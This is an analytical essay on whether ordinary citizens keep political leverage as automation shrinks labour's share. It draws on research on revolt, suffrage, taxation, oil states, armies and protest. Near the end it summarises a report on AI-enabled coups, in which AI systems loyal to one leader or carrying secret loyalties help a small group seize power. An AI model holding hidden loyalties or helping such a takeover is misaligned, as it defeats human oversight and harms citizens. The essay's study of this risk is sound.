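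Organising a revolt is difficult too. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rebels can deny the spoils to anyone who stays at home, and they set aside the problem that each person may wait for others to act. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) includes these difficulties in its model. One person's participation almost never decides the outcome, and people tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. In the model, revolt becomes worthwhile for individuals only after a sharp fall in living standards, and people get used to their new circumstances within roughly four to nine years. A slow decline therefore never makes revolt worthwhile, which matters if automation erodes wages gradually. The figures are rough because Ova takes the speed of adaptation from happiness surveys.

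Ova also argues that personalised media feeds make revolt harder to coordinate, because people no longer see the same things or know what others have seen. But he acknowledges studies finding that social media in Russia and mobile phone coverage in Africa increased protest.

The most important omission from the basic model is repression, which Acemoglu's lectures add. An elite pays for repression only in years when it faces a threat, whereas a democracy taxes the elite every year. In the earlier example, democracy would permanently cost the elite 42% of its income. Years with a threat carry only about 15% of the weight in the elite's calculations, so it would choose repression even if this consumed its entire income in each of those years. The elite extends the vote only if repression is extremely expensive or does not work.

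Greater inequality makes repression more attractive to the elite, because poorer voters would choose higher taxes. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Citizens of a fairly equal society would gain too little from a revolt to threaten one, while the elite of a very unequal society would rather fight than submit to the voters. By this reasoning, the inequality that full automation might bring would make new democratic concessions less likely, even if repression became no easier.

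### Evidence from Europe's suffrage reforms

British history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the bill that became the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The act followed years of riots and raised the electorate to 813,000, leaving some 23 million people without a vote. Lord John Russell proposed further reform several times in the 1850s, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. After an economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden adopted full parliamentary government in 1918, when its upper classes faced protests at home and had seen revolutions in Russia and Germany.

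Examples like these cannot show that fear caused the reforms, because unrest was common in nineteenth-century Europe. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the link between fear and reform more systematically, reasoning that a revolution in one country alarms rulers and encourages rebels in others. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and used the 16 largest to measure the threat from abroad facing each of 12 Western European countries. Some versions of the measure gave more weight to events in countries that were nearer or had a similar language.

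One additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform that year. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, urbanisation, war and fixed differences between countries. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. The estimate is less certain when they control for anything that affected all of Europe in the same year, because revolutions tended to come in waves.

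The effect was smaller in a broader sample of up to 21 countries, which included Russia and other parts of Eastern Europe where governments relied heavily on repression. It was also weaker where incomes were more unequal. Both results fit the idea that elites concede less when they can repress, or when they have more to fear from voters. But the Gini coefficients in the data ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so the study provides little evidence about an economy in which nearly all income goes to a few owners.

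News of a revolution can also spread ideas and tactics. Aidt and Jensen tried to separate their effect from that of fear by counting influential liberal writers from each country, at home and abroad, and found that the number of writers had no significant effect on voting rights. This count is a crude measure of what people believed, but the study is still good evidence that threats helped ordinary men win the vote. It does not show that they would have lost the vote if the threat had disappeared.

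Elites also tended to concede as little as they could. Some widened the electorate for the lower house of parliament while keeping control of the upper house, and others kept voting public so that landlords could see how their tenants voted. The number of people with the right to vote therefore overstates how much power new voters had gained.

### What the vote changed

If elites gave people the vote as a commitment to redistribute, redistribution should have followed, as it did in Britain. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. By one estimate, the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute much of this decline to the extension of the vote.

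A later study, by a team that included both of them, did not find this to be a general pattern. *Can Democracy Help With Inequality?* (2014), the team's summary reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that democracy raises tax revenue as a fraction of GDP by about 16% in the long run. A country that collected 20% of GDP would end up collecting about 23%. But the team found no robust effect on inequality. Their paper, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues' *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, also presents some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratisation in certain conditions, such as where a few people own most of the land.

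Democracy may not reduce inequality, for several possible reasons. Middle-income voters may direct benefits to themselves rather than to the poor. Democracy can also open careers to people whom the old regime had excluded, as in South Africa after apartheid, and some of them become much richer than others. The team's VoxEU column also suggests that elites can "capture" a democracy, because outcomes depend on de facto power as well as the law.

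In a model from Acemoglu's lectures, each large owner has enough at stake to spend money on political influence, but each ordinary citizen has too little. Democracy gives citizens an advantage. In the simplest version of the model, the owners increase their spending by just enough to cancel it, so they get their preferred economic rules as often as they would under a dictatorship. Owners spend more and win more often when there are fewer of them and they have more to gain.

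Full automation with concentrated ownership would produce those conditions. Citizens could then lose democratic control over capital while keeping the vote. The result is less bleak if a democracy can limit how effectively money buys influence, because elections then change which rules prevail in the model. The evidence on taxes also suggests that capture is rarely complete, but it gives little reason to expect that a working democracy would automatically respond to extreme inequality with massive redistribution.

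### War and taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that mass warfare explains high taxes on the rich better than democratisation or inequality does. In *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Scheve says that before 1914 no country's top income tax rate exceeded 10% and no inheritance tax rate exceeded 15%. Several of these countries had let most men vote for decades by then.

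The First World War changed this quickly. In examples from their book reported by Michigan Radio, France's top rate rose from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1919, and Canada's from 21.9% in 1917 to 72.5% in 1920. Rates rose less in countries that stayed neutral or raised smaller armies. During the Second World War, some top rates exceeded 90%, Scheve told Stanford News.

One explanation is that governments needed millions of men to fight and had to offer them something in return. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), Scheve and Stasavage prefer an explanation based on fairness. They argue that mass war gave supporters of high taxes a new "compensatory" argument, that people who could not risk their lives should give up more of their wealth. They quote David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, who said in 1914 that such men would not begrudge "a fair share of their possessions". They also point out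 that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, and that democracies raised these taxes more than non-democracies that mobilised.

The evidence that mass mobilisation and taxes are linked is stronger than the evidence for why. A critical review from the Cato Institute, also titled *Taxing the Rich*, accepts the correlation but finds the fairness explanation poorly supported. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* adds that, among 20 developed economies, those whose capital the war had badly damaged raised taxes on the rich much less, despite the strong moral claim for doing so, because their governments wanted to encourage rebuilding.

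If soldiers won these taxes through leverage, a state with automated forces would have no similar reason to tax the rich. If the taxes passed because people thought they were fair, citizens would need another compensatory argument for taxing the rich. People who lost their livelihoods to machines might have one, though they could not say that the state's survival depended on their sacrifice.

Mass armies had already become less important before modern AI. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to precision weapons and conclude that the conditions behind the old wartime argument for taxing the rich are unlikely to return soon. They also ask why so few countries still tax the rich heavily, according to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*. Yet citizens of rich democracies kept the vote after the need for mass armies fell and heavy taxes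 on the rich became rare. This is some evidence against the claim that rights disappear as soon as the leverage behind them weakens. It is only a partial test, because those states still depended on their citizens' work and taxes.

### Other explanations for democracy

Democracy may have come more from the demands of newly rich groups, who owned property but did not control the state, than from fear of the poor. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that merchants and industrialists wanted a say in government because they feared an unaccountable ruler would seize their wealth. In this account, rising income inequality can favour democracy because it often reflects the growth of such groups, while concentrated land ownership works against it.

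That mechanism does not depend on labour, so it could continue to work after full automation. But it protects people who own property. If many citizens owned productive capital, they would share an interest in restraining the state. A small group that owned nearly everything and also controlled the government would not need protection from the state. Owners outside that group might demand a parliament, but would have little reason to extend the vote to people without property.

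Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that property owners wanted the working class to vote. Most British members of Parliament disliked the idea, and one of its leading opponents warned that it would enable "the poor to tax the rich". Middle-class reformers mattered more in other places. *Protest and Social Movements in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)* describes how middle-class French reformers who wanted to extend the vote led a campaign of political banquets that helped bring about the revolution of 1848. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that workers on the streets of Paris then forced reluctant republican leaders to accept votes for all men.

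Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that elites may extend the vote even when nothing threatens them. When only a few people can vote, politicians win elections by handing out favours to small groups. With a larger electorate this becomes too expensive, so they compete by offering public goods, such as clean water and sewers. Most members of the elite may benefit from this change and so support a wider vote. Aidt and Jensen used urbanisation as a rough measure of the demand for public goods and found that it mostly had no significant effect on suffrage. This is weak evidence against the theory, since many things besides the need for sewers change as cities grow.

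This motive could also outlast human labour. Rich people would still want to avoid epidemics and wasteful patronage, but they might buy private substitutes for public services or use machines to provide those services without consulting anyone. The theory assumes that elites already compete in elections, so it cannot explain why they would keep holding elections.

A related theory, from the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav, depends directly on labour. As Acemoglu summarises it, owners of capital benefited from extending the vote because it was part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. Under full automation, owners would no longer profit from educating workers, so this reason for democracy would disappear.

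Party competition fits some events better than fear of revolution does. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a wider reform than the one he had helped defeat a year earlier, perhaps hoping new voters would reward his party. But the reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where Conservative support was concentrated, and the party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties regarded reform as inevitable and were trying to limit the damage. Parties in an automated economy would still want votes as long as winning elections gave them power.

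Democracy could also survive without leverage if people believe that everyone deserves a vote, whether or not the economy needs them. Acemoglu and Robinson object that Enlightenment ideas had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratised long after Britain and France. But they credit changing values with winning British women the vote in 1918 and 1928. They argue that the rich had less reason to resist women's suffrage because it had few consequences for redistribution from rich to poor.

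By that reasoning, moral beliefs are most likely to prevail when they require the powerful to give up little, so they would probably protect citizens' incomes better than citizens' control over capital.

Countries may also adopt democracy because others have done so. Aidt and Jensen found that reforms abroad made a country more likely to introduce its own reform in the same year, but had no significant effect on the share of men who could vote. In their model, rulers copy a neighbour's reform because they see it as a sign of a threat that they probably face too. If citizens could no longer threaten their rulers, a neighbour's reform would not be a sign of danger, and rulers might instead copy a neighbour that had stopped holding elections without suffering for it.

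## What citizens lose when the state no longer depends on their work

The threat of revolt comes and goes, but most governments need their people's work every day. That gives people leverage. They can strike, the government relies on their taxes, and it has a reason to spend money on their health and education because healthy, educated workers produce more.

The table shows roughly how much of this leverage remains as labour's share of income falls from about 60% to 10% and then to 1%.

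| Labour share | Output lost in a general strike | Most that taxes on pay could raise (share of GDP) | Extra tax revenue if schooling raised all pay by 10% (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.03% |

### Strikes and bottleneck workers

The strike figures use an elasticity of substitution of 2, which means machines replace workers fairly easily. Output during a general strike is normal output multiplied by the square of capital's share of income. When labour's share is 1%, a strike by every worker in the country would cut output by about 2%, similar to a mild recession. With an elasticity below 1, the same strike would still stop production altogether.

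Strikes have won political rights as well as better pay. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament into giving all adult men the vote, though some with property or education got extra votes. Workers who are easy to replace have done worse. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point to the years from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms were displacing hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

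Labour's share of income can understate how much a strike would disrupt the economy. A competitive wage reflects what one more worker adds, which may be very little even if production would collapse without the whole group. Suppose 10,000 technicians are the only people who can keep a country's power grid running. Their pay might be a negligible part of national income, but if they all stopped work, they could shut down the economy within hours.

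Oil workers were a small part of Iran's workforce, but their strikes in late 1978 cut off most of the country's oil exports and helped bring down the Shah. They were part of a mass movement, but a group in that position could just as easily bargain for itself. In a country of 50 million people, paying 10,000 technicians ten times the average income would cost 0.2% of national income. A government could afford that while it trained replacements or automated the job. Bottleneck workers can therefore keep strong leverage for a while after most people have lost theirs, but other citizens benefit only if those workers choose to use it for them.

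### The tax bargain

Rulers who need money from their subjects have a reason to consult them. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes a common account of early modern England and France, in which people demanded representation because the sovereign was trying to raise taxes. The reverse seems to have happened in Kuwait and Qatar, whose rulers became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil.

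The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxes lead to representation in the Middle East, where heavy taxation provoked revolts but did not lead to pressure for democracy. Ross's own statistics modestly support the idea. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 10, countries scored about 0.2 points higher for every additional ten percentage points of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits, goods and services. The association faded within two or three years. His measure includes taxes on company profits, so it does not isolate any effect of taxes on pay.

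Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much the taxable labour base shrinks in response to the tax. The table uses ε = 0.5, but the choice hardly matters at low labour shares because no government can collect more than people earn. The figures are also extreme, since reaching the maximum at a 10% labour share would require a tax of about 95% on pay. A more ordinary rate of 30% would raise 3% of GDP at that share, and only 0.3% if labour's share fell to 1%.

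The government would still need revenue, so it would still have to bargain with whoever supplied it. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. If corporate taxes came to supply most of it, then by the logic of the tax bargain, the owners of a few very large companies would gain a say in government.

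### Investment in people and the intelligence curse

Governments also pay for schools and hospitals because productive workers pay more tax. In the last column of the table, better schooling raises everyone's pay by a tenth and the government taxes pay at 30%. The extra revenue is noticeable when labour receives 60% of income but trivial when it receives 1%.

Schooling can remain a good investment even when labour's share of income is low. If that share fell from 60% to 1% while output per worker grew sixtyfold, average pay would stay the same. Educating a child would bring in as much extra tax as it does now, so schools would be just as worthwhile if they cost no more. But closing them would barely change the government's total budget. Full automation could remove even this limited incentive, because education would no longer make people more useful than machines.

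Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. If AI brings in the money instead, states and companies lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but that would not give anyone in power an economic reason to fund the school. Competition could make matters worse, since a state that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind one that did not.

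The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be worse governed and often poorer than one would expect. The idea draws on the theory of the rentier state, a state financed mainly by resource income. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the modern version of the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government receiving large payments from abroad could expand without taxing its citizens, and so became more independent of them and better able to bribe or coerce its opponents. Later writers summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the old American slogan.

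Ross distinguishes several ways in which oil might hold back democracy. Low taxes and generous public spending could weaken the demand for a say in government. A rich state could also prevent independent organisations from forming and spend more on repression. Finally, growth based on oil might fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that in other countries has bargaining power against elites. Full automation could have all of these effects, and the last one most directly.

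### Does oil really hinder democracy?

Ross tested the theory using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points on the ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That contrast fits the theory, because farming employs far more people for the same export income and little of the money goes straight to the state.

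The estimated harm was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the same field would lower the score by 0.16 points. Ross reported in a footnote that the main result, oil's effect on the score, was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

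Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept a large part of the profits from oil. A wave of nationalisations then raised governments' share, by one estimate from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice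 as often as oil producers. According to Andersen and Ross, Haber and Menaldo missed this because they followed resource-rich countries without comparing them with a control group. Those countries did become somewhat more democratic, but much less so than the rest of the world.

I find the timing of this break more persuasive than the size of the effect.

Over five years, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 if the break falls in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it falls in 1984.

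In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive.

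This is consistent with the rentier theory in reverse, with rulers giving people more say as oil money runs out. But the study cannot show that citizens gained power because the state needed their taxes again, since a government short of money also has less to spend on patronage and security forces.

Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general curse. Latin America's oil producers became democracies, as did Indonesia and Mexico. Smith and Waldner think any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the data suffer from survivorship bias, because they include the small principalities that lasted as separate states. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also find no robust long-run effect. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing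 countries and found signs of a curse when they did not control for earlier institutions that favoured democracy.

Researchers agree more on the narrower claim that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence for it, though they see no consensus that the resource curse exists. Ross (2015) reaches the same conclusion about authoritarian governments in a literature review. This does not mean that oil destroys established democracies, which is the case that matters most for rich countries adopting AI. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

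### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped this problem. Autor and Kausik cite it as a counterexample to their own warning about the political dangers of a falling labour share, because its sovereign wealth fund, worth over $300,000 per person, plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy from 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service long before it found oil. It also never stopped needing its workers. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and fuel exports were 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Norway shows that a well-run democracy can manage a windfall, but not what such a democracy would do if it no longer needed its people's work.

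Alaska comes closer to a government without ordinary taxpayers. It became a state in 1959, nine years before the discovery of its largest oil field, and abolished its personal income tax in 1980. Its politicians still have to answer to voters. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the annual dividend residents receive from the state's oil fund, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor on a promise to restore it. However, Alaskans live under a federal constitution that their state government cannot change, and the federal government still taxes their pay. Oil might have affected Alaska's politics differently if it had been an independent country.

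In the Gulf, oil money arrived before democratic institutions. Oman was desperately poor when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. He expanded public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but Omanis gained very little power over their government. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these mortality figures.

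Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a ruler who had held power since the 1970s. Oman built a welfare state, while most people in Equatorial Guinea remained very poor, and infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine describe in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. If so, Omanis had leverage that did not depend on their work. Drago and Laine doubt that such leverage would protect people from a state with advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons.

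### How far the comparison with AI holds

Even the most oil-dependent governments need people to drill wells, keep accounts and run ministries. Being needed does not guarantee workers political power. The Gulf states, for example, rely heavily on foreign workers but can deport them. Officials and engineers can at least obstruct a ruler, but AI could replace them. Oil states also sell to economies that run on human labour, and they know that their oil may run out or lose its value. That gives them a reason to educate their people for other work. Drago and Laine see no similar reason for a country whose income comes from AI to do this.

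The sums involved could also be much larger. Trammell and Patel put all natural resources at around 5% of world income, whereas under full automation nearly all income could come from capital. No oil state has existed in a world where every other country was also a rentier state.

Other differences make the comparison less alarming. The countries leading in AI include long-established democracies, and the evidence on oil gives little reason to expect those democracies to fail. Another difference is that income from AI would go to private companies first. In the oil data, the harm to democracy appeared when governments began to collect the profits themselves, so a state that let AI companies keep most of their profits might not behave like a rentier state. But it would depend on those companies instead, which would do little to restore ordinary citizens' influence.

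This creates a problem for anyone who wants to tax capital heavily and share the proceeds. The tax would make citizens richer, but it would also give the government a large income that did not depend on their work. Norway and Alaska suggest that this can be safe where voters already control the government, though the Gulf monarchies suggest that the money does not itself give citizens that control.

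### Steering technology to keep people necessary

One response is to try to prevent the loss of leverage. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine recommend "differential technological development", an approach promoted by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in which societies choose which of the possible technologies to build. Drago and Laine want developers to favour tools that make people more productive, so that ordinary people can still earn a living and challenge established elites long after AGI arrives. They accept that incentives do not determine everything, because cultures and institutions change slowly, but they think incentives shape societies in the long run.

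Trammell and Patel agree that governments can influence which technologies firms develop, but they think it is hopeless to try to keep labour essential *permanently*. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep a fixed share of income, wages must rise without limit. If a machine that fully replaces a worker can be built at some price, wages will eventually exceed that price, and the incentive to build it will then keep growing.

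For example, nobody would pay $1 million a year to run a machine that replaces a worker who earns $60,000. But even if the machine's cost never fell, it would become cheaper than the worker after about 95 years if wages grew by 3% a year, or after about 30 years if they grew by 10% a year, as they might in an economy with very capable AI tools.

A government could ban the machine however profitable it became, as it bans other profitable things. But it would have to maintain the ban while the gains from breaking it grew every year and rival countries remained free to build the machine themselves. Trammell and Patel's argument is therefore convincing against steering as a permanent solution, but much weaker against steering as a way to gain a few decades in which citizens would still have the leverage to demand a share of the capital or stronger limits on the state.

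## Whether ordinary people would keep any coercive power

Citizens whose work no longer mattered could still have leverage if their rulers relied on them to use force, or feared they might use it against the government. Governments have needed large numbers of people to fight their wars, and soldiers and police who would obey orders to act against their own neighbours. People can also disrupt a country or revolt without any soldiers or police joining them.

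### The rise and decline of the mass army

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage compiled data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and attributed the mass army largely to the railway. Earlier armies mostly fed themselves from the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry soldiers with their food and ammunition, and the telegraph let commanders direct such large forces.

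In wartime, the average great power had 1.7% of its population under arms in the nineteenth century and 3.4% in the twentieth. The average army grew from about 480,000 to 2.8 million. Comparing each country with itself over time, Onorato and colleagues found that wartime armies were about two million larger after 1859, the first year railways played a major part in a war. They found no similar increase after the French Revolution, which many scholars regard as the start of mass warfare. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming effective, the share of the population in uniform fell back to roughly its level before 1859. The evidence for this decline is weaker than for the earlier rise, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and nuclear weapons had also changed how they prepared for war.

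Large armies gave governments a reason to treat ordinary people better. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites began to provide public goods, and took less for themselves, so that people would agree to fight, according to a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). These armies also needed men whom governments had previously excused. For much of the nineteenth century, a wealthy Frenchman could pay someone to serve in his place, but France ended that practice in 1872. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. A few countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of the First World War.

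But soldiers did not always get a vote in return. Onorato and colleagues point out that mass mobilisation tends to go with *equal* rights, which may be very limited. The Chinese Communists' army of the 1940s, for example, fought after land reform had abolished the privileges of landlords, but China did not become a democracy. A ruler who needs soldiers has to offer them something, but land or schools may be enough.

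Full automation would remove the leverage citizens have from being needed as soldiers, but citizens of Britain and the United States mostly lost that leverage when conscription ended, in 1960 and 1973 respectively. Their armies and police forces still consist of people, however, and even a small force can refuse an order.

### When soldiers and police refuse orders

In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević lost power. Refusals like this may help explain why unarmed movements have succeeded more often than armed ones. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

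Stephan and Chenoweth argue that soldiers are more reluctant to attack unarmed people, and that attacks on them often bring larger crowds onto the streets. Changing sides is also safer for a soldier when the other side isn't armed. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the data to 2019 and covered 565 completed campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. It counts a campaign as a success if the campaign achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

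| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Movements might choose nonviolence mainly when they face weak or restrained governments, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Chenoweth reports that nonviolence still has an advantage after accounting for the type of regime, its military strength and how much repression it used.

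The evidence on defection is less settled. In openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, Chenoweth says defections by security forces "dramatically increase" a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. *Disaggregating Defection*, a newer study, describes the evidence that nonviolence causes defections as limited and mixed. It finds that nonviolent campaigns make large-scale shifts of loyalty more likely, but only shifts of certain types.

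Defection can be a result of a movement's success as well as a cause of it. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, proposes that soldiers are most influenced by whether they benefit from the regime and whether they think it is fragile. Soldiers who expect a government to fall have a reason to abandon it. But a government with a large income from machines could reward loyalty generously. If its security forces had shrunk to 0.1% of the population, it could pay each member ten times the average income for 1% of national income.

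Automation would weaken this check even if the remaining soldiers were as willing to refuse as before. Suppose half of a government's security personnel stop obeying orders. If people do all the work of repression, the government loses half its capacity, but if machines do 90% of it and can operate without those people, it loses only 5%. Technicians might still be able to disable the machines, but like the power-grid technicians in the earlier example, they would be few enough for the government to watch closely and pay well.

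The same problem applies to coups against elected governments. Suppose a plot needs ten people, each of whom has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, there is a 60% chance that all ten will. If the plot needs 100 such people, the chance is only 0.6%. Real plotters can manage without some of their recruits, and people influence each other, but refusals and warnings to the authorities are much less likely to stop a plot that needs fewer people.

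In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for most of the people whose help a coup now requires. A head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company might then seize power with very few human helpers. The three researchers are particularly concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems.

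A coup like this could happen before full automation, because the plotters would need machines only for the work that human opponents could otherwise refuse to do. While most people still had jobs, citizens could therefore lose the protection that soldiers provide by refusing orders.

### Protest and surveillance

Movements were succeeding less often even before AI could do much of a soldier's work. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s and has been about half that since 2010. Violent campaigns have recently succeeded 8% of the time. In the earlier model, that rate is barely enough to make revolt worthwhile, even if the elite takes 95% of income and does not punish rebels who fail.

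Chenoweth blames the decline mainly on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. More than half of recent campaigns have had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gives governments an excuse to crack down. Social media makes it easy to gather a crowd quickly, but the organisers often have no plan for what to do next, and the authorities can use the same technology to identify them. Governments have also learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, though Chenoweth finds this explanation less convincing. The figures therefore don't show that new technology has defeated protest.

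Chenoweth thinks movements depend too much on demonstrations and advises them to make more use of strikes and other ways of withdrawing cooperation. In February 2020, for example, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong got the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China. Under full automation, people could still march, but they would lose the more disruptive tactic of striking, because hospitals could run without them.

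The clearest evidence that AI can suppress unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts to compare prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

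That shows officials expected the technology to help. To test whether it did, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which officials cannot control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether protests break out locally too. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where security agencies had already bought more facial-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and surveillance cameras reduced it by half, whereas cameras alone made no clear difference.

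Officials did not buy AI at random, so places that bought more of it may have differed in other ways. But AI that local governments bought for other uses, such as hospitals and schools, did not have a similar effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments. The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and the study covers only local unrest, so it cannot show whether facial recognition would stop a national movement. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

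They also found that these purchases helped the technology spread. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so a government that wanted such tools would not have to develop them itself.

The police forces in the study hired fewer people in the year after buying facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of their recruits did desk work instead of patrols. Software can identify a protester, but someone still has to interpret the results and make an arrest. Robots may not be able to make arrests any time soon. None of the simulated humanoid-robot tasks described earlier involved a person trying to get away, and general-purpose language models still fail many of them.

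Automating weapons depends less on progress in robotics, because missiles and armed drones do not need robotic hands. If a person has to approve each attack, that person can refuse, but a government could remove this safeguard by changing its rules, without waiting for better technology.

### Power through the ability to destroy

Trammell and Patel concede that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. But they argue that people could still have power by being "sufficient for destruction", and that AI might give more people this ability, for instance by helping them engineer biological weapons. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. Such threats are illegal today, but they regard that as a political choice.

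Threats such as releasing a virus would probably not give citizens control over the state. A threat works only if rulers believe the person making it will carry it out if they refuse and hold back if they agree. Someone who released a virus might kill his own family and would no longer have anything to bargain with. Rulers might still pay a person who threatened to release one, since the money would be trivial in a very rich economy, but that would encourage others to make the same threat.

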